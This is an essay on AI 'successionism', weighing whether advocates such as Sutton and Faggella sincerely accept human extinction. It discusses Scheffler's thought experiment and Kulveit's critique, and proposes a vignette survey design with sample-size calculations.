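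People who think AI successors would be good have a reason to help build them, but working on advanced AI is only limited evidence that someone holds this view. The work usually pays very well, and many people would do it for the salary or the interesting problems. Some do it because they fear extinction and hope to make the systems safer. If an advocate took a large pay cut to do this work, that would be fairly strong evidence that she means what she says. Finding out what particular advocates have given up for their views would require looking more closely at each person's circumstances.

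Plans for children and savings are the easiest to misread, because they depend on whether people expect extinction as well as whether they accept it. In 2025 Nate Soares, who runs an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, told *The Atlantic* that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. He thinks extinction would be a catastrophe. Someone who would welcome extinction in 2300 has as much reason to save as anyone else. The economist Joel Slemrod reported in 1986 that Americans tended to save less when the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of nuclear war, stood nearer to midnight. Other things changed in those years too, but if people saved less because they feared nuclear war, their lower saving wasn't a sign that they favoured it.

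Having children is no better a test of whether people mean it. Tomas, who argues in his seminar that extinction would not be bad, has a daughter he adores. He may have wanted a child for the ordinary reasons, and his argument doesn't imply that people alive now should give up family life. People also stay childless for reasons unrelated to the fate of the species.

### A world without children

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler devised a test in the form of a thought experiment. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he borrows a premise from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no one has been born for years, and the people now alive will be the last. Scheffler conjectures that most of us would lose confidence in the value of much of what we do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in starting work that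 would take decades to help anyone. He thinks the loss would spread to art and scholarship, and perhaps even to ordinary pleasures. If he is right, the value we find in our own lives depends much more than we realise on strangers living after us.

The scenario suits the question about extinction because nobody is killed in it. If Tomas thinks only that a world without people would be no worse, he shouldn't much regret the empty world when he imagines it, whatever he feels about his own last years. We could also add machines that nurse the last generation and carry on with science afterwards. If that consoles him, he seems to care about succession, as his argument implies. If he still mourns, he cares about human beings in particular, which his argument leaves out.

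His distress could have other causes. Growing old in a dying society would be sad even for someone who saw nothing wrong with what came after. Other philosophers have questioned Scheffler's prediction. Susan Wolf, in a comment published in the same book, suggested that people might recover and find reasons to go on caring for one another and for what they enjoy. In that case, Tomas would be calm because he was resilient, not because he had nothing to regret.

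Scheffler finds it puzzling that people are calm about humanity ending in the far future but might despair if it ended with the present generation. In the film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The audience laughs because everyone knows that humanity will end eventually, and nobody stops doing homework over it. Our calm about the far future may be shallow, or we may value a reasonably long human future rather than an endless one. If the second explanation is right, a person could sincerely accept extinction in a billion years but reject it in fifty.

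Evidence on how people would react is mostly indirect. Schubert and colleagues described a similar event in the sterilization condition of their experiments, but they asked how bad the outcomes were, not whether participants would still go to work. Ah Reum Kang and colleagues (2017) studied behaviour at the end of a virtual world. They analysed 270 million records from a trial of the online game *ArcheAge*, whose players knew that the company would delete all their characters when the trial finished. A few players turned violent towards the end, but most did not. Players largely stopped completing quests and improving their characters.

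This is weaker evidence for Scheffler's conjecture than it appears, because the players lost their own characters as well as the world. A player has little reason to train a wizard who won't exist next week, even if other characters survive. To test the conjecture, the company would have had to let everyone play out a full life and stop only new players from joining. Players can also leave a game easily, whereas the last human beings would have nowhere else to go.

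People's predictions about themselves in such a world also deserve some suspicion. Three quarters of the people FeldmanHall and colleagues asked failed to predict which way behaviour would change in a simple experiment with £20. Tomas has even less evidence to draw on when he imagines the last school closing.

### Accepting extinction and wearing a seat belt

The main objection to all these tests is that someone can sincerely think extinction acceptable and still protect herself. Marta may believe that the world would be no worse without people and also wear a seat belt, see a dentist and scream if a robot attacks her sons. Her behavior is consistent with that belief, just as Tomas could consistently dread living through an extinction that he thought would leave the world no worse off.

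The objection is right that self-protection is poor evidence against acceptance. It is weaker when applied to someone who says extinction would be good, because she has a reason to help bring it about. However, how much she should sacrifice depends on how good she thinks extinction would be, and she may reject any method that involves force.

The objection also doesn't apply to choices where self-interest is absent. If a belief has no influence even on those, it is hard to see in what sense the person holds it. Suppose a researcher lets Tomas decide whether $100 of her own money goes to a project that would help humanity survive after 2200 or to one that would help machine minds flourish after that date. Neither he nor Ida will be alive then. If he really thinks that only the amount of good experience matters, and that machines will have more of it, he should choose the machines. If he chooses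 the humans, he can't say he was protecting his family.

Making people pay for their choice discourages joke answers, but it also lets selfishness affect the result. If they spend someone else's money instead, most of the selfishness is removed, but the joke answers return. A researcher could ask for both kinds of choice and check whether the results agree.

### Calling it terrible and doing nothing

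Most of the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed said that human extinction would be bad, and many wanted preventing it to be society's highest priority. Presumably few of them have done much to prevent it. If we doubt that someone finds extinction acceptable on the grounds that they do nothing to bring it closer, we should also doubt that people who do nothing to prevent it think it terrible.

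Piotr has several possible excuses. He may think extinction is very unlikely, or not know which organisations would use his money well. One person's gift also makes almost no difference to a danger that threatens eight billion people, and he would get the same protection if everyone else paid. Economists call this free riding, and it leads people to contribute too little to things they sincerely want. Governments also spend too little on preventing plagues they don't want. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord noted that the international body overseeing the ban on biological weapons had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

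People who build AI have fewer of these excuses. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of them ran companies that were developing the most advanced systems, and those companies kept developing them. These executives can't claim to have no influence, though they can argue that a less careful rival would take their place if they stopped. They may believe this, but it is also convenient for them to believe. To judge whether they mean it, we would want to know what they do when caution costs them money and no rival is close behind.

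For most people, doing nothing to prevent extinction is weak evidence of whether they accept it, because nearly everyone does nothing. Suppose that 99% of people who accept extinction give no money to prevent it, and that 97% of people who call it terrible don't either. Learning that someone gives nothing then raises the odds that they accept extinction by only about 2%, while learning that they give triples the odds that they think it terrible. So a researcher with limited funds would learn more by studying the few people who act.

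## Judging a named advocate

People who say in public that it would be acceptable for AI to replace us have usually said it more than once and given reasons. That makes them easier to judge than a survey respondent, who can tick a box without having to explain it. But we have to start from what they said, not from headlines about them.

### Richard Sutton's condition

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an essay by David A. Price about people in AI whom he called "cheerful apocalyptics". One of them was Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton told Price there was nothing "sacred" about humankind and that people might one day stop being the most interesting part of the universe. Sutton also said "I think it would be OK" if humans really were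 stopping the universe from becoming as good as possible.

Sutton's remark is conditional on humans holding the universe back. A doctor who says it would be fine to close a hospital that was making its patients worse has not called for any hospital to close. It is also unclear what Sutton meant by "it". He had just been talking about losing our place as the most interesting part of the universe, so he may have meant that loss and not our extinction. "OK" suggests "not bad", but "good" would be the more natural word if we were holding the universe back, because our departure would then improve it.

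Sutton had explained himself at greater length a month earlier, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said succession was inevitable because no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

This is an argument about what will happen, and it isn't conclusive. Countries have banned biological weapons without a world government, so the lack of one doesn't prove that nobody can restrain AI. Sutton also said that power would pass either to AI or to "augmented humans", so not necessarily to machines. Patel accepted all four steps and still wanted to influence the result.

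Sutton expressed his approval afterwards, saying we should be proud of starting a "great transition in the universe", from things that copy themselves to things that somebody designs. He thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad", which made him open to change. But he accepted that some kinds of succession would be bad, and said of any change that "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people".

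An AI that killed everyone would clearly be imposing a change on people. The two interviews are consistent if Sutton's "OK" covers only a gradual or voluntary end, or if he prefers voluntary change but would give that up for the sake of the universe. An interviewer could ask him what he meant.

His other statements are similar. The abstract of a talk by Sutton, in *The future of AI*, describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and concludes that we should embrace it. That doesn't follow, since ageing is inevitable too and few people embrace it. At the University of Toronto he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and suggested that they might take their place as our "successors", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

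Sutton has therefore expressed much the same view to several audiences in different words. The view also fits his politics, since he thinks we should prefer cooperation to control based on fear, among people as well as machines. This is good evidence that he sincerely welcomes AI succession, but the evidence that he accepts human extinction is much weaker because it rests on one conditional sentence.

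### Larry Page at second hand

People often call Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, a successionist, but they know his view secondhand. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page argued with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Landymore quotes the book's paraphrase of Page's position, that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) adds that Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing.

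Musk competes with Google and is humanity's defender in the story, so he has a reason to tell it. Tegmark had less at stake, though Musk had given Tegmark's institute a large donation that year. The argument probably took place. But Page could have welcomed digital life without expecting anyone to die, and people exaggerate when they argue with friends at parties. The story is also more than ten years old.

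On 5 October 2026, Musk himself posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has little left to do. The philosopher Émile Torres writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took Musk to mean that machines should replace us.

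They may be right, since Musk compared people to something that is no longer needed once it has started the next thing. But he didn't say what would happen to people afterwards, and someone can be proud of starting something and still intend to be there when it succeeds. Musk took the other side in 2015, so he may have changed his mind. He may also have been joking or have meant something milder, and a single post isn't enough to tell.

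### Rooms where most people agree

Daniel Faggella, the entrepreneur who hopes for a "worthy successor", told Price that the seat of all moral value until the end of the universe "will not be f*cking opposable thumbs". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said at the event that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree.

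In his talk, according to Vox, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that may be the most precious thing in the universe. He said humanity carries the torch for now, but AI might carry it much further and experience kinds of bliss we can't imagine. He asked whether we shouldn't let it, and the audience applauded loudly. By this reasoning, an AI that felt nothing would not be a worthy successor, because consciousness would end when it replaced us. Faggella is therefore defending replacement by some possible AI, not by whatever AI a company happens to build.

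Afterwards a couple of dozen people went for drinks on a hotel balcony. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox journalist Sigal Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived. He said AI systems have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in a sense. "So on the cosmic level," he added, "I'm okay with it." He accepted extinction more plainly than Sutton did.

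A biologist at the same gathering hoped that people would merge with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through. Torres's *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* argues that the word "successionism" leads readers to overlook people with views like the biologist's. They would welcome the end of our biological species, but only if transformed versions of us replaced it. Such a person's answer to "Would you accept human extinction?" might depend on whether he counts a mind copied onto a computer as human.

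Hugo de Garis spent years trying to build artificial brains. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a conflict between "Terrans", who would forbid godlike machines, and "Cosmists", who would build them even at the risk of human extinction. He sided with the Cosmists, though he also wrote that he feared for his grandchildren. He reported that when he asked audiences to vote, they split about evenly.

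The half of an audience that de Garis reports can't be compared directly with the roughly 7% who called extinction good when Coleman and colleagues asked, because de Garis asked whether the risk was worth running. People can vote to take a risk while strongly hoping that extinction doesn't happen. His figure is also his own impression of his audiences, who weren't a sample of the public. They had chosen to attend a talk on godlike machines and had just heard an enthusiast describe them. De Garis can think the risk is worth running, as a Cosmist does, and still fear for his grandchildren without contradicting himself.

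Jaron Lanier also gave testimony when he told Price that the number of people in AI who want humans to "get out of the way" is small. He knows the industry from the inside, so his impression is some evidence, but he is also an outspoken critic of Silicon Valley. He gave no number, so "small" could mean 1% or the unsourced 5% to 10% that people repeat online. "Get out of the way" is also ambiguous, since it might mean retiring or dying.

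A listener might also mistake someone who calmly expects a kind of succession, but doesn't want it, for a successionist. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI laboratory who casually told her that a hopefully benevolent AI would end up ruling us permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but much better than what he feared most, which was that everyone might die.

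### The argument for succession

Someone could sincerely hold the view that human extinction from AI would be acceptable, even after careful thought, because there is a serious argument for it. Most people accept that it would be wrong to torture a gentle and thoughtful creature from another planet for fun, even though it isn't human. So belonging to our species can't be the only thing that gives a being moral worth. Perhaps what matters is whether it can have good and bad experiences.

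If so, a machine that had such experiences would matter too. Its experiences might be better than ours, and there might be far more machines than people. Suppose the resources that keep one person alive could support 100 machine minds, each with a life as good as a person's. The resources that now support eight billion good lives could then support 800 billion. Anyone who thinks a world is better the more good life it contains should prefer the world with 800 billion.

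Some people add that humans may well destroy themselves anyway, for example with engineered diseases. If so, they say, the realistic choice is between a future with intelligent machines and one with nobody in it.

Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says he no longer believes humans are a stepping stone to machines, but still finds the arguments for that view compelling. One of them is that we have no physical feature that would keep us superior to machines for ever. This is probably true, but it does little to support the view, because being better at things wouldn't make machines matter more than us or entitle them to take our place.

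"Machines would be good" does not imply "it would be good if humans died out". If the machines' lives and ours are both worth having, a world with both is better than a world with only one, unless keeping us takes more from the machines than our lives are worth. That is more or less Sutton's condition. It seems unlikely to hold for long, because the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Machines spread across the solar system could leave us the whole planet and lose very little. Someone who judges only by adding up good lives would still want the machines to have Earth's share of the sunlight, but most people would see this as a reason to reject that way of judging.

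The machines might also feel nothing. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit warns that we could irreversibly give up all value while we still understand consciousness poorly. Adding up lives doesn't protect us from this mistake, because with 100 machines for every person, replacement has the higher expected value once the chance that the machines are conscious exceeds 1%. But the same reasoning favours waiting, because a few centuries spent finding out whether they are conscious would take up very little of a future of billions of years and could prevent a universe with no experience in it.

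Kulveit also points out that advocates tend to defend the claim that some succession might one day be good, then treat that as support for whatever succession we are likely to get. He adds that humanity is still far from as wise as it could become, so a wiser humanity should make any such decision. One reader thought this conceded too much, because most people would not want their descendants to dwindle away even if humanity had become as wise as it could.

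Most people want their children to inherit the future, and Kulveit says that successionists could succeed mainly by force or deception. This lack of consent is a strong objection to the claim that causing human extinction would be permissible, but not to the claim that a world of happy machines would be no worse than ours.

Samuel raises a different objection in Vox, that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". A successionist could answer that the machines would be valuable to themselves. But she has a point about loyalty. If Marta may save her own sons before two strangers, perhaps humans may also favour humanity without claiming it is the best thing in the universe.

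Sutton and others reply that we should think of AI as our children. Sutton asked Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Sutton made a similar comparison in an interview with Patel, Patel replied that the Nazis were humans too, and that we would be quite concerned about handing power to a future generation of them. Parents also try to give their children good values before the children become powerful, and hardly any parents would think it acceptable for their children to kill them.

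Someone could consider all this and still believe that human extinction would not be bad if the machines were conscious and happy and nobody was forced. Tomas, who argues for something close to this in his seminar, could probably defend that version. People who know the objections usually attach conditions like these, and people who want to shock usually don't, so the conditions are a rough sign of whether someone has thought about the subject.

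### Believing what is comfortable

Kulveit suspects that something other than the arguments wins most people over to successionism. He thinks that people who build AI feel tension about speeding up something they know might be dangerous. They may also be sad that machines will make them obsolete, frightened of a catastrophe, anxious to be on the winning side, and used to thinking of technology as good. Accepting successionism relieves all of this, because they can then believe that the future will be good and that they are heroes on the right side of history for building it.

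As Kulveit says, other beliefs would relieve the same discomfort. An engineer can tell himself that the risk is small, or that it's better for careful people to build advanced AI first. These beliefs are more common, so discomfort doesn't explain why somebody would choose succession over them. Kulveit also expects the discomfort to be greatest among people close to the development of advanced AI. But Hans Moravec looked forward to our "mind children" decades before such systems were near, and some successionists don't work in AI at all. One reader of the essay thought most of them had never felt any fear or sadness to relieve, because they had always assumed that progress is good.

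Another reader objected that Kulveit could have written nearly the same essay about AI safety, because people who warn of disaster might enjoy feeling that they know an important secret or that they are the ones who will save the world. Kulveit largely agreed. He said he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of belief in AI doom and had made notes on it. He added that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it, and accepted that he could have used several examples.

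He also defended his choice of example. He argued that successionism doesn't help anyone predict or build things, and that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms he was writing about, so something else must explain its spread. That is reasonable if the arguments for it are as poor as he thinks, but if they are better, they may simply have persuaded people. His explanation therefore depends largely on his judgment of the arguments, which his critics wanted him to defend first.

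A correct explanation of why an engineer became a successionist wouldn't show that the engineer doesn't mean it. A mother whose son is accused of theft may believe he is innocent because she couldn't bear for him to be guilty. She still believes it, and she acts on it when she tells the police he is innocent and lends him her car.

Kulveit's explanation works only if people at least partly believe that extinction would be acceptable, because the engineer can't ease his conscience with a claim he thinks is false. If that is his motive, it is some evidence that he means what he says. But a founder who is vice signalling, as Qureshi describes, can impress his friends by sounding ruthless whether or not he believes what he says.

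A belief held because it is comforting may be less stable than one based on arguments. If the engineer left for a job in a hospital and no longer felt guilty, his successionism might fade within a year or two. That would suggest the belief had depended on his old job, but it wouldn't show that he had been pretending.

### Two men at the symposium

Faggella and the researcher on the balcony attended the same event and said similar things, but we know far more about whether Faggella means it.

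Faggella has continued to express the view. He hosts a series of interviews about worthy successors, including *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode with Sutton. He has also put the view in terms of thumbs and torches, and in a post that Kulveit quotes, he called "dumb apes forever" a poor ending for life on Earth. He connects the view to a wider belief about the value of consciousness, which he uses to decide which successors to reject.

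He does less well on concrete description, because he talks about thumbs, chromosomes and torches rather than anybody's death. It would help to ask him how he pictures the last year of human life, who would be alive then, and whether he would still approve.

It is also hard to say how much he has lost by holding the view. He risks ridicule, and organising interviews and symposiums takes time. But he works in AI market research, and the subject has brought him eminent guests, press coverage and a room full of people from leading laboratories. Sutton was already famous, so he had less to gain or lose by speaking out.

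The researcher made a remark over drinks, to a journalist who had promised not to name him. He faced no penalty for it, and the people around him were likely to approve, but he also couldn't become famous for it. He may have said it in private for years, or only thought of it that evening.

We can test the researcher's sincerity against the reason he gave. He was content for humans to die out because AI had learned from human writing. In the abstract for his talk, Sutton predicts that future AI will learn from its own experience instead of from human data. If Sutton is right, the researcher should find the prospect of extinction much less comforting. If he says it makes no difference, the human spirit wasn't his real reason.

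He also said that he was okay with it "on the cosmic level", which leaves open how he feels about it on other levels. Like Tomas, he might be appalled if someone asked him about his own family. We can't rule out that his remark was only a verbal endorsement.

Losing a job over such a remark is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. If a company fires an engineer for posting that he would accept human extinction, the firing shows what the company thinks. It is evidence that the engineer meant it only if he expected to be fired and posted anyway, or if he refused to retract the post when doing so would have saved his job.

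### Adding up the evidence

We can be more exact about how much each piece of evidence should change our minds. Suppose Leila, a programmer, writes on her blog that human extinction would be good if conscious machines replaced us. Knowing nothing else about her, we think there is a 30% chance that she means it. The figures here are invented.

We then find out that she has written the same thing, in different words, for six years. Suppose 60% of sincere advocates would keep it up that long, compared with 15% of insincere ones. The evidence is four times as likely if she is sincere. To use it, we turn the 30% into odds, which are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43, and multiply by four:

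0.43 × 4 ≈ 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 are a probability of 1.71 / 2.71, or about 63%.

Next, we learn that she turned down a well-paid job to work on machine consciousness. Suppose 30% of sincere advocates would do this and 10% of insincere ones. The odds that she is sincere then triple to about 5.14 to 1, a probability of 84%.

But multiplying by three assumes that six years of blogging don't change how likely an insincere person is to refuse the job, and they might. Leila's readers now know her as the woman who wants machines to take over, so even if she were insincere, taking the job might embarrass her. We should therefore ask how many insincere people *who had blogged for six years* would refuse it. The table assumes that the refusal rate among sincere people stays at 30%.

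| Insincere long-term bloggers who would refuse the job | How many times as likely if she is sincere | Probability that she is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 91% |
| 10% | 3 | 84% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 72% |
| 30% | 1 | 63% |

In the last row, the refusal adds no evidence, because her reputation would have led her to refuse whether or not she was sincere. A connection can also strengthen the evidence, as in the first row. Perhaps some insincere people blog for attention and others refuse jobs to seem principled, but very few do both.

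The result also depends on the starting figure. If we had started at 10%, the two original pieces of evidence would have raised it only to 57%. Two people who disagree about how many successionists are sincere could therefore agree about everything Leila has done and still disagree about whether she means what she says.

For real advocates we would have to guess all these numbers, but we can often see whether the pieces of evidence are connected. Sutton has described AI as a great step for the universe in a talk and in an interview. A speaker who has prepared a point tends to repeat it, so the second occasion adds less evidence than the first. He made his remark that change should be voluntary in conversation, replying to Patel, so we may learn more from it about what he thinks.

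Tegmark's and Musk's accounts of Page overlap almost completely. We can be more confident that the argument at the party happened because two people remember it. But both accounts describe the same dispute, so we learn little more about what Page believes from the two together than from one alone.

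## A study that would separate the explanations

The study proposed here would describe an AI-caused extinction to about 2,200 adults, vary the details from person to person, and then check whether those who accepted it stood by their answers.

Humphreys (2025), in *Survey experiments*, complains that researchers often don't make clear whether they want to describe people's views or find out what causes them. Counting the people who accept extinction is description, and an accurate count needs a representative sample. Whether a later date makes people more accepting is a question about causes, and answering it depends mainly on assigning the dates at random. This proposal gives priority to causes because a better count of people who tick "agree" wouldn't show why they tick it.

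### What people would read

Each participant would read one vignette, a short description of an imaginary situation. Researchers vary the details of vignettes systematically to find out which ones affect people's judgments, as Atzmüller and Steiner explain in *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* (2010). Here the date would be next year, in 100 years or in 10,000 years. The text would either mention the reader's family or not, people would either die or become unable to have children, and either happy AI systems or nothing would remain. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. One of them reads:

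> Imagine that next year, AI systems that their owners can no longer control release a gas that spreads around the world. Within a day it painlessly kills every human being, including your family. Nobody agreed to this. No human being will ever live again. The AI systems soon break down, and nothing remains that can think as people did.

Another differs from it in all four respects:

> Imagine that in 10,000 years, AI systems that their owners can no longer control release a gas that spreads around the world. Within a day, it painlessly makes every human being infertile. Nobody agreed to this. People live out their lives in good health, and after they die no human being will ever live again. The AI systems carry on and lead long, happy, conscious lives.

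The researcher would learn little by comparing only these two, so she would compare everyone who read "next year" with everyone who read "in 10,000 years", whatever else their versions contained.

The date is when the gas spreads, because the last people would live for about another century after births stopped. If the date is next year, "your own family" means Marta's two sons. If it is 10,000 years away, the phrase means remote descendants she can't picture, so it should matter most in the earliest version.

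The study has to vary the date of extinction and the vividness of the question separately, because otherwise a researcher could mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of people call extinction next year acceptable when the question mentions their family, and 8% do when it doesn't. For extinction in 10,000 years, the figures are 5% and 9%. The later date adds one point, and leaving out the family adds four. A researcher who tested only a vivid version set next year and a bland one set in 10,000 years would find a five-point difference and might attribute all of it to the date.

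Readers also draw conclusions from a date. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling a country "a democracy" changes what people believe about where it is. Someone who reads "in 10,000 years" might likewise assume that people had already merged with machines. Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Asking readers to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't help.
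- Stating background details helped, but only with those details and others closely related to them. This is why both versions say that the gas is painless and that nobody agreed to it.
- Writing a chance event into the story tended to help with all background beliefs. Here, a random fault in a timer could set the date, but that would make a strange story stranger, and readers would still imagine a different world in 10,000 years.

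The researcher should therefore also ask about a detail that the text omits and the date shouldn't affect, such as whether the owners had been reckless. If the answers differ by date, the date has changed something besides how distant the event seems. The versions should also be similar in length. An experiment described on Political Violence at a Glance, a blog about conflict research, found larger effects with short vignettes, apparently because readers made different assumptions about the missing details.

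Twelve more versions would replace "AI systems" with "chemical plants", and nothing that can think would remain. People have called extinction good in surveys that had nothing to do with AI. If as many people accept extinction in the chemical version as in the AI version where nothing that can think remains, their answers reflect views about humanity rather than AI.

A separate group would see only the statement that Marta saw, "It would be acceptable if AI replaced humanity", and would answer the same questions as everyone else. Coleman and colleagues recommend comparing general questions about extinction with concrete ones, which this group would allow. If many people accept the bare statement and few accept any of the vignettes, some of those who accept the statement probably have something milder than extinction in mind.

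Each person would read only one version in the first interview. In *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016) asked Austrians what pay was fair for various employees. They showed each person only male or only female employees, so that nobody could guess that the study was about unequal pay. Marta would soon guess the purpose of this study if she saw two dates.

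### What they would be asked

After the vignette, participants would answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" to four questions, one for each meaning of "acceptable":

- Good: "All things considered, would this be a good thing?"
- Not bad: "Would it be a bad thing?"
- Permissible: "Would it be wrong to build the AI systems, knowing that this would happen?"
- A risk worth running: "Suppose the AI systems would cure every disease, but there was a 5% chance that this would happen. Should people build them?"

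Someone who accepts extinction in all four senses would answer yes, no, no, yes, while someone who says "yes" to everything would call the same event both good and bad. A survey of philosophers announced in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* also separates the question of whether extinction would be good or bad from whether causing or allowing it would be wrong.

Participants would then write a sentence or two explaining their answers. After that they could pay 50 cents to cancel the researcher's $5 gift to a group that works to prevent extinction. They would have to type "cancel", which should prevent most accidental cancellations.

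This choice is needed because answers to vignettes can be a poor guide to behaviour. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 job applications to German employers, and eight weeks later showed the same employers nearly identical applicants in a survey. The survey answers didn't match the real responses well. Pickett (2025) objected that the applicants differed in their photographs and names, among other things. The objection weakens the study's evidence against vignettes, but it doesn't show that vignettes predict behaviour.

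Four weeks later, the researcher would again survey everyone who had accepted extinction in any of the four senses, along with an equal number of people who had not. Half would read the same version again, and half would read it with a different date. Everyone would then see two dates side by side and say whether the date should make a difference.

That last question matters because someone can sincerely prefer a later extinction, since humanity would have had another 10,000 years and nobody alive today would lose anything. If Piotr accepts only the later date and gives this as his reason, the date has affected his answer, but he may well mean it. If he says instead that the date shouldn't matter, distance is a more likely explanation.

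### What each explanation predicts

For each of the five reasons, the table shows what to expect from people who accept extinction for that reason. Within a column, the same letter means the same expected result.

| Why they accept it | Their four answers | When the version changes | Written reason | Same version a month later | Paying to cancel the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They believe it | Consistent (A) | Acceptance follows their reasons, e.g. rises if happy AI systems remain | Says what matters and why | Usually the same (B) | Sometimes, if they said "good" |
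| Distance | Consistent (A) | More acceptance at later dates | Abstract, with nobody dying in it | Usually the same (B) | Rarely (C) |
| Carelessness | Often contradictory | No change (D) | Blank or irrelevant | Often different | Rarely (C) |
| Self-expression | Consistent (A) | No change (D) | A complaint, joke or slogan | Depends on whether the mood or loyalty lasts | Rarely (C) |
| A different reading | Consistent (A) | More acceptance of the bare statement than of any vignette | Describes something else, such as losing jobs | Usually the same (B) | Rarely (C) |

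Belief and distance are hard to tell apart because both predict consistent answers that last for a month. The study would separate them mainly by changing the date of the extinction and by letting participants cancel the gift. The gift can only test people who call extinction good, since those who call it merely acceptable have no reason to pay.

The written reason is the only outcome for which all five explanations make different predictions. It is also the easiest to misjudge, because a chatbot may have written it, and a researcher who expects distance to matter may see abstraction in reasons that aren't abstract. Two people who don't know which version a participant read should classify the reasons independently.

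The results would show roughly how much of the acceptance each explanation accounts for, but they would seldom show which explanation applies to a particular person. Marta, for example, reads only one version at first, so nobody can know what she would have said about another version that day.

### How many people it would take

To compare two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a two-sided 5% test, the number of people needed in each group is

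*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who accept extinction in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. To tell 7% from 12%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0651 + 0.1056) / 0.0025 ≈ 535

So each group needs about 540 people. With one group for each of the three dates, that makes 1,620 people, or 45 for each of the 36 versions. The same people also provide the comparisons for family, manner of extinction, and what remains. Another 540 would see the bare statement, making 2,160 in all.

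That is plenty to test the distance explanation in its strong form. If a later date raised acceptance from 6.5% to 28%, as the original experiment on time would suggest, 45 people per group would be enough. But the newer estimate implies a rise from 6.5% to only 7.6%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0608 + 0.0702) / 0.000121 ≈ 8,490

With about 8,500 people per group, the three dates alone would require 25,500 people. The smaller study can't replace this one, because even if it found exactly 7% acceptance at two dates, the true difference between them could be as much as three points in either direction.

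These figures are for people who call extinction good. About a third of people decline to call it bad, and for a share that large, groups of 540 are only enough to reliably detect a difference of about eight points or more. Testing whether one detail changes the effect of another, such as whether the family matters more if extinction comes next year than in 10,000 years, takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size. The researcher should name her main comparison before she starts, because with four questions and several details to compare, she would otherwise probably find something "significant" by chance.

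### Cheaper routes

Showing each person several versions would save money. Treischl and Wolbring, in *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments*, found that 86% of the studies they reviewed did this. Guidelines from Britain's National Centre for Research Methods allow up to ten vignettes per person. But *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, a 2025 draft, points out that the evidence most often cited for asking people the same question before and after a change comes from six experiments. All of them used convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers. Extinction is also an unusual subject, and a person who has just condemned an extinction set next year may feel obliged to condemn one set 10,000 years from now.

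The researcher could instead put one question to a large panel and follow up with the people who accept extinction. If she asked 20,000 people and 7% called extinction good, she would have 1,400 to study, compared with about 110 among those who read the vignettes in the main design. But selecting people by their answers causes several errors.

If 10% of the panel picked one of three answers at random, about 670 of the 1,400 would be careless respondents. Acceptance would also fall at the next interview, because everyone in the group started by accepting extinction and any change of answer would lower it. A researcher who showed them a vivid vignette between interviews might wrongly attribute the drop to the vignette.

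She would also miss people who rejected extinction the first time but would accept it the second time. If only 2% of the other 18,600 are like this, there are 372 of them. She most needs these people if she wants to know whether a later date would lead people who rejected extinction to accept it. To include them, she could follow up a random one in ten of those who rejected extinction and count each one ten times.

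Recruiting from a community costs even less. Schubert and colleagues wanted people devoted to preventing extinction, so they advertised in the Effective Altruism Newsletter and in social media groups. They recruited 196 people, of whom 83 named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, and 71 remained after an attention check. Among those who saw the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad, a far higher share than in the general public. This suggests the question measures something related to what people do.

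A group of committed successionists could serve the same purpose here. If the study can't distinguish people who have argued for succession for years from people who tick a box, its measures are too weak. But results from a group recruited at a symposium wouldn't show how common the view is or whether Marta shares it.

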